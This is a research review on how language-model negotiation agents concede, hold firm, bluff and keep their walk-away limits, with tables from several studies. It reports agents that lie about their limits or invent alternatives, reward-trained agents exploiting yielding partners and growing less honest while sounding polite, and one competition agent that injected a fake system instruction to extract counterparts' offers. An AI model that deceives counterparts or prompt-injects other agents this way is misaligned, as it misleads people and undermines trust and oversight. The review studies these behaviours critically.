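More recent studies don't show that all language models concede too early. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business-school negotiation courses and found that GPT-5 did as well as trained students or better. However, it tested only models that had first shown they could walk away from a case with no gains available, so its sample favours models that can refuse. Results still varied among the 13 models included. When each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself, GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent of the possible joint gain and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for pairs of students. These percentages measure how well the two sides traded one issue against another, not how firm they were.

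In a supply-chain game, the models' mistake was closer to negotiating for too long than to agreeing too quickly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that language models reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for a program playing the theoretically optimal strategy. Delay lowered the payoff in this game, so the models kept only 66.2 per cent of the possible value, compared with 96.4 per cent for the program. The number of rounds doesn't show which side gave way.

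Anthropic's office marketplace offers a more direct comparison, because some employees got an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 and others got the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a lab-grown ruby that both models sold in separate runs. The Opus agent opened at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. The Haiku agent opened at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Haiku conceded, but the opening prices accounted for $20 of the $30 difference in sale price. Employees who asked for aggressive selling got higher prices, but according to Anthropic this was only because their agents opened higher.

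Zhang, Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage for stronger models in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covered more than 30 models and 5,000 games. More capable agents increased the joint gain and also took more from weaker ones. *TERMS Bench* compares some later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with simple programs that concede at fixed rates of 1, 10 and 30 per cent. Its main score is the share of the zone that an agent captures, and the o3 results showed that this share can be high even when an agent concedes fast. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, so it is still unclear whether those concede too early.

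### Is agreeableness to blame?

A popular explanation for early concession is that developers train language models to be agreeable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model can become sycophantic, going along with whatever the other party seems to want. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, argue that such a model has an incentive to concede even if it can work out that it shouldn't. They present this only as a candidate explanation.

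Bergemann and colleagues similarly suggest that the cause is a mismatch between the demands of bargaining and training that favours fluency and agreeableness. Qian and colleagues point to training on cooperative conversations, caution when there is no feedback about results, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes, but they call the underlying causes opaque.

Some evidence suggests that an agreeable manner can lead to concessions. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents prompted to have different personalities argued over a refund. Highly agreeable agents had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10 per cent for most of the conversation. But these personalities came from prompts, which may not have the same effect as training.

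An agent can also be friendly without giving way. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition in which participants from over 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones. One successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. A deliberately ruthless agent did poorly because its counterparts kept walking away. Making an agent colder is therefore probably not a good way to make it firmer.

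Agreeableness also does not easily explain why some models hold out. In the first house experiment, two copies of GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median of $228,500, fairly close to the middle. But in the follow-up, which included the house details, the selling copy took nearly everything from the buying copy, even when the buyer had the stronger position. A model that was simply eager to please would probably give ground as the seller too. In the tournament, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded slowly as a seller and had the lowest deal rate in that role, 91.7 per cent, which suggests it was too firm.

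Lack of skill probably explains some of the early concessions. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) found that a small model often conceded too much once it met resistance, and that further training on negotiation made it choose its concessions more carefully. Imitating good examples can also help. Bergemann and colleagues made small models firmer by training them on transcripts of more selective bargaining. Neither result rules out agreeableness as a contributing cause. A direct test would compare how one model bargains before and after RLHF, with the same limits and instructions.

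Such a test would need to cover both roles. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer in the tournament but an average seller, even though it had the same training in both roles. A general tendency to please would presumably affect both. The seller names the first price and the buyer has to respond to it, and sellers captured most of the gain in nearly every pairing. Flash may have been especially bad at resisting a high opening price. GPT-4o-mini had the opposite weakness in the house negotiations, where it gave everything away as the seller.

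## Reward training: refusing to move and feigning interest

One way to stop an agent from conceding too early is to score it on the deals it gets, so that giving something away for nothing lowers its score. Lewis and colleagues tried this on Deal or No Deal in 2017, and He and colleagues tried it on CraigslistBargain in 2018. Their agents held out for better terms, but so stubbornly that many people left without a deal.

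### Self-play and rollouts

Lewis and colleagues improved their imitation-trained model in two ways. One was the reward training described earlier, also called self-play because the model negotiates with a fixed copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because the messages drifted away from human language when both models learned.

The other method, dialogue rollouts, made the unchanged imitation model concede less. The model drafts ten replies and simulates five continuations of each. It can write both players' lines because imitation training taught it to predict both. At the end of each simulation, it predicts how the players would divide the items and counts its own points. It then multiplies those points by the probability it gives to that division, because players score zero if their entries conflict.

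How well rollouts guide the agent depends on how closely the simulated partner matches real people. For example, an agent might have to choose between accepting an offer worth 5 points and repeating a demand worth 8. If the simulated partner gives in to the demand four times out of five and otherwise leaves, repeating it is worth 6.4 points on average, so the agent repeats it. But if real people give in only two times out of five, repeating it is worth 3.2 points on average, and the agent should have accepted the offer.

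Lewis and colleagues tested the two methods separately and together, against the imitation-trained model and against Mechanical Turk workers. In the table, the tested agent's score comes first, and failed negotiations count as zero.

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
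| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The combined agent scored almost twice as much as the imitation model and nearly always reached a deal with it. With people, it reached a deal only 57.2 per cent of the time and averaged 4.6 points, no better than the 4.7 of the imitation model it was meant to improve on. It outscored its human partners only because their average dropped from 5.8 against the imitation model to 4.2.

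The lost deals account for the poor result. When the combined agent and a person did agree, the agent averaged 8.0 points and the person 7.1. If it had closed as many deals as the imitation model on those terms, it would have averaged about 6.1. (This is probably optimistic, since the people who left may well have been the ones facing the worst offers.)

Lewis and colleagues present reward training as an improvement over imitation in negotiations with people, but reward training alone raised the score only in completed deals, from 6.2 to 6.4. With failures included, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the best agent used rollouts without reward training.

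### A perfect price in one deal out of five

The CraigslistBargain results are more extreme. He and colleagues trained their dialogue-act model for 5,000 simulated dialogues against a fixed partner trained by imitation. As described earlier, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its target, 0 for a price halfway between the two targets, and −1 for no agreement.

In negotiations with people, the trained agent had an average utility of 1.00, which means it typically got exactly the price it wanted. But only 22 per cent of its negotiations ended in a deal.

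The average utility of 1.00 can't include the failed negotiations. If each failure counted as −1, the completed deals would need an average utility of about 8 to produce that figure. For the buyer of the $275 television, a utility of 8 would mean a price of roughly minus $100. Even if failures counted as zero, the price would have to be about $45, far below the buyer's target of $192. The published fairness scores, which measure the gap between the two sides' utilities, also fit only if the −1 penalties are left out.

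The agent's average reward with people was therefore about 0.22 × 1.00 + 0.78 × (−1) = −0.56. The same calculation gives about −0.11 for the imitation-trained model that He and colleagues started from, and about −0.15 for people. So training the model to maximise this reward greatly reduced the reward it earned with people. It would have had to close about twice as many deals to match the imitation-trained model.

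The word-level model did slightly better, at about −0.38, but hardly negotiated. As a buyer it usually opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Its three most common sentences made up 81.6 per cent of everything it wrote, and its conversations averaged 2.5 turns.

He et al. saw the same pattern on Deal or No Deal, where reward training cut the act-based model's average score from 5.2 to 3.3 and its deal rate from 67 to 38 per cent. The word-level model would choose an offer and then keep repeating a sentence such as "i need the ball".

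### A partner that always gives in

Both teams blame the simulated partner. He et al. report that it often agreed after the agent insisted for a few turns, whereas people got annoyed. Lewis et al. found that people often preferred getting zero points to giving in to an opponent who wouldn't compromise, but their simulated partner didn't behave this way.

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) includes a dialogue in which an imitation-trained partner gives up everything it values. The players are dividing two books, a hat and three balls. The hat is worth 7 points to the partner, each ball 1 and the books nothing. The reward-trained agent asks for the balls, the hat and a book. The partner offers the balls and one book, which would leave it the hat. The agent replies that it will take the balls and the hat, and the partner says "deal". The partner gets both books and scores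 zero, the same as if it had walked away.

An agent earns more reward by ignoring refusals if its training partner usually gives in after refusing. Over thousands of practice conversations, the agent will learn to treat "no" as temporary. Chawla and colleagues found that two copies of such an agent get stuck, each repeating its demands.

The partner is so agreeable because it imitates the human dialogues in Deal or No Deal, most of which end in agreement. The rules of the game probably contributed to that, because the average dialogue was over before players had the option of ending without a deal.

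The simulated partner may also explain why the combined agent would start a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counteroffer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues, messages that start this way tend to come at the end, and the other player rarely reopens the negotiation. In a simulation based on those dialogues, putting "I agree" in front of a demand therefore makes the demand look more likely to succeed. This makes it harder to track what has been settled, because "I agree" no longer marks a final position.

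In the Fitbit chat discussed earlier, the human seller is serious about refusing, turning down $36 twice and then saying "I am not going lower than $50". The bot responds with a binding offer of $36, and the chat ends in a rejection.

He et al. rewarded this bot for the length of the conversation, not for the price, so it may have repeated the question to keep the seller talking. The final offer is harder to explain this way, because a negotiation without a deal scored −1 however long it lasted. But the bot may have had little information about how firm the seller was, since the dialogue-act code for the seller's sentence was probably the same as for a friendly suggestion of $50.

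However, insistence can help both sides. In one of Lewis and colleagues' examples, a book is worth 6 points to the agent, a hat is worth 4, and three balls are worth nothing. The agent asks for the book and the hat. The human refuses, asks for the book and offers everything else. The agent says "Ok" and then asks for the book and the hat again. The human checks that they would get all the balls, then accepts. The agent gets 10 points and the human gets 6, compared with the 3 the human would have got under their own proposal.

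### Partners that can refuse

One solution to the problem of a partner that always yields is to train against one that doesn't. Chawla and colleagues tested this on Deal or No Deal with six agents that each played about 100 people.

They varied the reward and the training partner. The reward was either the agent's own points or a "fair" score, equal to its points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two players' points. Under the fair score, an 8–4 deal is worth 5 to the player with 8 points, and a 6–6 deal is worth 6 to each player. The partner was the usual imitation model, an agent already trained on its own points ("selfish"), or an agent already trained on the fair score. Any training conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, with zero points for both sides.

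| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Own points | Selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

For agents rewarded only for their own points, replacing the imitation partner with a selfish one cut the share of failed negotiations from 19.8 to 9.7 per cent. The agents apparently learned to concede because their training partner would otherwise hold out until both scored zero.

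Chawla and colleagues favour this agent over the others. The case for it is weaker if only the agent's own score matters, because the six agents' scores did not differ significantly. The people who played against it gained the most, averaging 6.18 points compared with 4.70. The fair reward also kept failures low with every training partner, so changing the partner isn't the only way to reduce them.

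The researchers tried to train one agent against many kinds of partner so that it could learn when to hold firm and when to concede, but training became unstable when the partner kept changing. They also suspect that conversations in this game are too short for the agent to tell what kind of partner it is facing.

A more basic limit of this game is that its walk-away point is always zero, so any concession that saves a deal is better than no deal. An agent that learns this and then sells a bookcase for Ana, who can get $50 from the shop, might accept less than $50.

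In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, as a buyer against a seller played by the same model. The seller had a minimum price, and the simulator blocked any reply in which it went lower, so its refusal to go below that price was final.

The buyer's reward was the share of the available gain that it captured. In Tom and Ana's case, where a deal is possible from $50 to $65, Tom would score 1 by paying $50, 0.5 by paying $57.50, and 0 by paying $65. No deal also scores 0, so this reward correctly puts Tom's walk-away point at $65. An offer above $65 would end the negotiation with a score of −1.

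Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and its share of the gain rose. Between rounds 12 and 20 it opened so low that negotiations often ended in deadlock. After that it learned to make concessions and argue its case, and its results improved again. An agent trained against a partner that always yields might never leave the early, greedy stage, because nothing would punish it. The comparison with 2017 is imperfect because the model, the task and the reward all differ.

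Liu and colleagues report that the trained buyer also did well against sellers stronger than the one it trained with, and against sellers with hostile personas. This is encouraging, but a language model playing a hostile seller may put up with more than an annoyed person would.

### AI counterparts that walked away

In the competition that MIT Sloan describes, a ruthless AI agent called "The Art of the Deal" lost so many deals to walkouts that it struggled to gain much for itself.

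*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations from the competition. The 253 participants all used GPT-4o-mini without training it, so an agent's toughness came from its prompt. Agents with more dominant instructions got better terms when they reached a deal, while those with warmer instructions got worse terms but reached more deals. Lewis and colleagues' reward-trained agents had faced the same trade-off when negotiating with people.

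The same model, GPT-4o-mini, typically conceded the whole range as a seller in Shah and colleagues' house negotiations. One likely reason it could be tougher here is that the organisers told every agent it could walk away. If so, a developer may be able to make a training partner less obliging just by telling it that it can leave.

An AI counterpart would still have to leave at about the same point as a person would. There is some evidence that the two react similarly. Vaccaro and colleagues compared how AI agents and people rated their negotiations and found a moderate correlation of 0.54. However, the ratings measured how satisfied the counterpart felt, not when it quit.

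The agent that gained most for itself, "Inject+Voss", had a better way of deciding when to insist. It sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their opening, middle and best offers, and assured them that it would not see the answers. Whenever a counterpart then made a worse offer than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It could safely keep pushing because the counterpart's answers had already shown that its position was tentative. Counterparts rated the experience poorly, which put the agent in the bottom 4 per cent of all agents.

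### The books that were worth nothing

Lewis and colleagues also reported that their agents had learned to bluff. In their example, an agent that used both reward training and rollouts negotiates with a human over four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat is worth 5 points to the agent, and the other items are worth nothing to it. Each book is worth 1 point to the human, each hat 2 and the ball 2.

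The agent opens with "You can have the ball if I can have everything else." The human refuses, saying that the ball won't give them anything, although it is worth 2 points to them. The agent then says, "I need the hats and you can have the rest", and the human accepts. The agent gets all 10 of its possible points from the hats, and the human gets 6.

Lewis and colleagues think the agent pretended to want the books so that it could later give them up as a "compromise", and they report numerous similar cases. They consider imitation an unlikely source because people in the data were generally honest, so the imitation model would give a deceptive message a low probability. Rollouts could still choose such a message if it led to a high score. They conclude that the agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to, and note that deceit is a complex skill that children acquire relatively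 late.

The evidence for this striking claim is thin. With only the word "numerous" and no count, we can't tell whether the reward-trained agents did this more often than the imitation model or people did.

The agent might also have simply been asking for too much in its opening offer. It never says that the books matter to it. An agent that only counts points loses nothing by asking for worthless items along with valuable ones, so a habit of demanding nearly everything would produce the same dialogue. It is also unclear whether demanding the books helped, since the human accepted the second offer immediately and might have accepted it as an opening offer.

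Lewis and colleagues say that deceit requires a hypothesis about the other side's beliefs, but rollouts contain no explicit model of those beliefs. The rollouts simulate what the other player might write, based on the conversation so far and the agent's own item values. If large opening demands tend to lead to good deals in the simulations, the agent will choose them, even if it has no internal representation of what the human thinks the agent wants.

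Whether this rules out deception depends on the definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that some philosophers require an intention to create a false belief, while others think that causing one can be enough. On the looser definition, the 2017 agent may have deceived the human without any model of the human's mind. But showing this would have required asking the human what they thought the books were worth to the agent.

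In a dialogue from Chawla and colleagues, the agent asks for a ball and a book. The human wants the book, and the agent settles for the ball and two hats. The book was worth 2 points to the agent, so its demand was tentative, not feigned. Someone who read only the messages could not tell this agent from one that had been bluffing.

A better test would use many games in which one item is worthless to the agent. Researchers could count how often the agent demands that item and later gives it up, and compare this with the count for the imitation model. They could then make the agent open by demanding only the items it values. If its final score stayed the same, the extra demand was probably just overasking. If the score fell, the demand had helped the agent, but researchers would still need to check whether it changed what the other player believed.

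Newer experiments can make it harder to tell whether an agent discovered feigned interest by itself. *IB-RL* (2026), a study of reward training that includes Deal or No Deal, instructs its agent to "concede low-value items strategically" and to choose no deal only after repeated attempts have failed, or if the other side's demands leave it almost nothing. If this agent asks for books that are worthless to it and then gives them up, it may be following the instruction about low-value items.

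### How often do language models deceive in this game?

Abdulhai and colleagues provide the kind of count that was missing in 2017, though for different models. They had eight language models, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, hold conversations in four settings. These included Deal or No Deal and a setting in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. A separate model that knew the facts judged each of the speaker's messages.

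The judge marked 39.5 per cent of messages in Deal or No Deal as deceptive, the highest rate of the four settings. But Deal or No Deal scored lowest on what the team calls belief misalignment, a measure of how much further the listener's beliefs were from the truth after the conversation than before it. Its score was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models' many misleading statements apparently did relatively little to mislead listeners.

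For feigned positions, measuring the effect on beliefs is more useful than counting deceptive messages, because a bluff gains nothing if nobody believes it. The effect on beliefs also correlated more strongly with human ratings of deception (0.79, compared with 0.67 for the message count).

Telling the models to maximise their score reduced belief misalignment in this game. Abdulhai and colleagues think a clear goal may leave less room for deceptive framing. This is some evidence against the idea that any agent pursuing points will start to bluff. But the evidence comes from prompting, and training a model on its score for thousands of conversations could have a different effect.

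### Bland words, aggressive offers

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its share of the available gain, with no deal scoring zero. They trained only the buyer in some runs and only the seller in others, against the untrained model. GPT-5.2 rated how honest each agent had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side even to its own disadvantage.

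The agents became better bargainers and less honest, although nothing in the reward referred to deception. When the trained agent knew both limits and its counterpart didn't, as in training, buyers' honesty fell by about 0.35 points. Sellers' honesty fell by 0.44 with one training algorithm and 0.72 with another. The trained buyers also lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the zone of possible agreement, which would save Tom nearly $7 on the bookcase.

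The sellers whose honesty fell most pushed prices so high that the average deal was slightly above the buyer's limit. Tom would have paid about $65.40 for a bookcase he could buy elsewhere for $65. This looks like another case of an agent exploiting a weak partner. The untrained buyer was sometimes willing to overpay, so the sellers learned to ask for too much, even though their deal rate fell by 28 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' simulator guards against the opposite problem by not letting the seller accept a price below its cost.

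Training one model to play both roles against itself also produced an unbalanced result. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and the two copies closed fewer deals than untrained copies did.

A developer who monitored only the messages would have had trouble seeing the dishonesty, because the seller sounded polite both before and after training. In one negotiation over 5 kg of salt, the buyer's limit is $6.17 and the seller's is $4.52. The untrained seller says it is happy to offer a fair price and asks for $5.50. After training in both roles, the seller says it is "looking for a fair price that benefits both parties" and asks for $7.00. They settle on $6.50 in the next round, which is a loss for the buyer.

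In this example, GPT-5.2 gave the trained seller an honesty rating of 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit, but the seller's opening message doesn't mention a limit. The judge may have reacted to something in the second round, or it may have treated the high price as a lie. If it often treated high prices as lies, some of the measured drop in honesty is a rise in toughness. Anyone repeating the experiment should rate the claims and the offers separately.

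Language models can also make explicit false claims without any training in bargaining. In the same study, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller says it can't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread, although its limit is $1.32. Shah and colleagues found that some models invented outside alternatives, which make a tentative price sound firm. The rates were 7 per cent for o4-mini, 5 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and 3 per cent for people. These differences may not mean much, because there were only 100 negotiations per model and another language model labelled the tactics. The models invented alternatives more often when the prompt left out the details of the house, perhaps because they had fewer real arguments to use.

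Reward training can also reduce deception if the reward penalises it. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model on the house-showing task with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reduction of 77.6 per cent. They describe the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the average task score was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 instead of 0.53, and scores varied a lot between conversations.

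They did not try the penalty on Deal or No Deal, and it might be awkward to use in bargaining. In their task, a seller can simply tell the truth about whether the house has a garage. But Ana is entitled to keep her $50 limit private. When she asks for $80, Tom may well conclude that her limit is higher than it is, so a penalty for causing false beliefs could punish an ordinary opening price as well as lies.

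## Testing whether an agent keeps its own walk-away point

An agent selling Ana's bookcase must refuse any price below her $50 limit. If it sells to Tom for $57, we don't learn whether it would have refused $45. Tom could pay up to $65, so the agent may have accepted the first price that sounded reasonable. A better test is to reverse the limits, so that the shop offers Ana $65 and Tom can buy elsewhere for $50. Any deal then means that at least one agent has broken its limit.

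### Running the test

A developer can test an agent in five steps:

1. Give each side a private limit before the talks start, along with the outside alternative that justifies it.
2. Make about a third of the cases no-gains cases, and don't tell the agents which ones.
3. Run the agent as both buyer and seller, against several different counterparts.
4. Record every binding offer or acceptance that breaks the agent's own limit, even if the software blocks the deal. Record who ended the talks, too.
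5. Report the share of no-gains cases in which the agent broke its limit separately from its deal rate in the other cases.

The developer also has to decide in advance how to treat a deal exactly at the limit. Bergemann and colleagues allow it, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a negotiator who gains nothing from a deal may prefer to leave because of the effort or risk involved. When the talks cover more than price, the tester has to score the whole package. For example, a job candidate with another offer might accept a lower salary in return for a better bonus.

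An agent can avoid a bad deal without choosing to leave, so it matters who ended the talks. From the halfway round onward, the simulated counterpart in *TERMS Bench* can walk away, but only if the agent's current offer is beyond the counterpart's limit. It leaves with probability σ(−4.5 + 30*d* + 1.5*t*), where *d* is how far the offer is beyond the limit on a normalised scale, *t* rises from 0 at the halfway round to 1 at the last, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the halfway round, the counterpart has about a 5 per cent chance of leaving if *d* is 0.05, and 82 per cent if *d* is 0.2.

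In a no-gains case, any offer within the agent's limit fails to meet the counterpart's. If the two limits are far apart, the counterpart will usually leave first, so the agent gets a correct result just by holding its position. A counterpart that keeps making offers until the last round would be a harder test.

### Why one deal rate is not enough

Suppose a developer runs 300 negotiations, 100 of them no-gains cases. Four agents might produce these results:

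| Agent | Deals in the 200 cases with a possible gain | Deals in the 100 no-gains cases | Overall deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 200 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Careless | 160 | 40 | 66.7% |
| Eager | 200 | 100 | 100% |
| Stubborn | 100 | 0 | 33.3% |

The careless agent has the same overall deal rate as the ideal one, although it missed 40 good deals and made 40 bad ones. The eager agent has the highest deal rate, but a third of its deals should never have happened. Looking only at the no-gains cases isn't enough either, because the stubborn agent does as well there as the ideal one.

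The deal rate can be a poor guide to how well an agent bargains, even when every case counts towards profit. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), language models sold packages of car options to simulated buyers whose budgets were hidden. Kimi K2.6 closed all 7,500 deals in the first round, for an average profit of $4,514. A simple program that opened high and came down in steps closed only 73 per cent, but averaged $14,774. Even a program that chose its moves at random averaged $6,572.

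The best of the three main models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, closed 99 per cent of its deals and averaged $6,749 in profit. When Lei gave it a longer prompt that explained the task in more detail, its deal rate rose to 99.9 per cent but its average profit fell to $4,143. These results mainly concern selling too cheaply. The main results don't separate sales below cost, which would break the seller's limit, from sales at a small profit.

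### One strong buyer

In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, buyers almost never broke their limits in the no-gains cases, with rates of at most 0.4 per cent. Sellers did so more often, but the averages are misleading:

| Seller | Average over all five buyers | Against o3 | Against the other four buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 9.5% | 0% |
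| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 3.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| o3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column follows from the other two because each average covers five buyers with the same number of cases. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 23 of 200 negotiations with o3 and in none of its 800 negotiations with the other buyers. Sellers broke their limits 55 times in 5,000 no-gains negotiations, and 50 of those 55 breaches were against o3.

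Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models have a systematic difficulty with the seller's role, but the breakdown by buyer points more to one buyer, o3. They also say that o3 pressured weaker sellers into irrational deals. The violation rates are consistent with this, but they don't show on their own which of o3's tactics worked. A developer who had tested GPT-4.1 only against the other four buyers would have concluded that it never sells below its limit.

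o3 itself did nothing wrong in most of these deals. It stayed within its own limit and bought something for less than it was worth to its principal. That is why a tester should record which side broke its limit, and not just that a deal took place.

The test also needs enough cases to detect rare violations. If an agent keeps its limit in all 200 cases, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). A tester would need about 3,000 cases without a violation to rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent. An agent that bargains thousands of times a week might well need a test of that size.

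### What the prompts required

The agents with these low averages had very explicit instructions. The system prompt listed a ban on deals with negative utility as a critical rule. It also required the agent to identify the situation, recall its limit, calculate its utility and only then decide. A separate part of the prompt required this calculation before the agent used the commands for offers and replies.

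Bergemann and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that frontier models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no gains are possible. They cite earlier studies to support this claim, but their own tournament gives it only limited support. The eight violations by buyers and 55 by sellers amount to at most 63 bad deals in 5,000 no-gains negotiations, or about 1.3 per cent. The claim does fit GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash when they sell to o3. It might also fit the same models without the mandatory check, but the tournament didn't test that. Removing the check from the prompt and rerunning the no-gains cases would be an easy way to find out.

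The violation rate also doesn't measure whether the agents walked away. In one of the paper's sample negotiations, over a used laptop, the seller's minimum is $1,100 and the buyer's maximum is $850. After one offer each, both say they can't go past their limits, and the buyer quits. Two agents that kept haggling until the tenth and last round would get the same score, because neither accepted a price beyond its limit. The difference matters to a principal who is paying for the agent's time or has another buyer waiting.

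### Training a small model to refuse, then to agree

The same team ran a pilot study to see whether training could improve two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the first stage, these models learned to imitate a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate with itself in the simulator, filtered the transcripts, and split each one into examples that trained the smaller models to predict each turn from the turns before it. In these transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 bargained fairly selectively and sometimes walked away.

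In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned the small model to be the buyer or seller in negotiations with GPT-4.1 and trained it with rewards. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model plays the same scenario eight times and each attempt's reward is compared with the average of those eight.

After each stage, the models played 400 no-gains cases and 400 cases with a possible gain against GPT-4.1, and the same number against o3-mini, which they had not met in training. Before training, the 8B model as a seller broke its limit in 4.0 per cent of no-gains cases against either counterpart. Imitation reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 0.25 per cent against o3-mini. Reward training then raised it to 4.0 per cent against GPT-4.1 and 6.5 per cent against o3-mini.

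Against o3-mini, the number of deals went from 16 with the untrained model to 1 with the partly trained model and 26 with the fully trained one. The rise from 1 to 26 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 16 and 26 could be, so it is less certain that the fully trained model was worse than the untrained one.

### Why the reward allowed bad deals

Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to their reward, which is the sum of four parts:

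*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + share

Parsing and execution measure whether the agent's commands are well formed and whether they run. Consistency measures whether the agent avoids accepting a worse offer than one it has already rejected, or proposing worse terms than its counterpart has already turned down. None of these three parts compares the price with the agent's limit. The last part is the agent's share of the available gain, which is 0 if there is no deal or if the agent accepts a deal at a loss.

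In the reversed bookcase case, Ana's limit is $65 and Tom's best offer is $48. Suppose Ana's agent plays it eight times, quitting four times and accepting $48 four times. If its commands all work and its offers are consistent, every attempt gets 1.5 points for the first three parts and 0 for the share. All eight attempts score the same, so training on this case gives the model no signal about whether to quit or accept.

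If the reward also subtracts 1 point for a sale below the limit, the four exits still score 1.5, but the four acceptances score 0.5, and the average is 1.0. GRPO divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation, which is 0.5. The exits get a weight of +1 and the acceptances get −1, so the model learns to exit.

In the original case, where Ana's limit is $50, the model still learns something without a penalty. If Tom offers $53, accepting gives the agent a fifth of the available $15 and a total score of 1.7, while quitting gives 1.5. With four attempts of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.1, so accepting gets +1 and quitting gets −1. Because the scores are divided by their standard deviation, even an offer of $50.15 would push the model towards accepting almost as strongly.

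The cases with a possible gain therefore train the model to accept rather than quit, while the no-gains cases don't train it to refuse. A model that reliably compared each offer with its limit could still learn to accept only the good ones, but the 8B model apparently learned to accept bad ones too.

A very small penalty might not prevent this. An agent that is bad enough at arithmetic can't tell whether an offer is above or below its limit. About 65 per cent of the scenarios in this environment allow a gain. If the agent accepts everything and gets an average share of 0.4 in those scenarios, its expected reward is 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 per negotiation, compared with 0 for always quitting. A penalty of *c* in the other 35 per cent changes this to 0.26 − 0.35*c*, so accepting everything is worse than always quitting only when *c* is above about 0.74. The reward that Liu and colleagues gave their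 buyer, described earlier, would meet this threshold, since it scores an offer above the buyer's limit at −1.

The flawed reward does discourage some bad deals. If a profitable price is available, an agent that sells at a loss gets a share of 0 and misses the points it could have earned by holding out. This may explain why violations fell from over 30 per cent to under 5 per cent during reward training, as Bergemann and colleagues report. But the starting figure is hard to reconcile with the test results for the imitation-trained models, which showed violations of around 1 per cent or lower.

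The 14B model went through both stages with the same reward, and as a seller it never broke its limit in more than 0.25 per cent of no-gains cases. Its larger size may have helped, but the researchers also trained the two models differently, updating all of the 8B model's parameters during reward training and less than 1 per cent of the 14B model's.

### The opposite error

After imitation, the 14B model became so selective as a seller against GPT-4.1 that it missed about half of the deals that could have benefited both sides. Its deal rate in these cases fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. The no-gains cases alone don't show this problem, because the model appears to succeed on them at every stage.

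The table shows both models selling to GPT-4.1. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the share, which is roughly the fraction of the possible gain the seller captured, counting missed deals as zero.

| Seller | Limit broken (no-gains cases) | Deal rate (other cases) | Share when a deal was made | Share including missed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 4.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% |
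| 8B, imitation | 0.5% | 70.3% | 60.6% | 42.5% |
| 8B, imitation and reward | 4.0% | 78.3% | 31.7% | 24.8% |
| 14B, untrained | 0% | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% |
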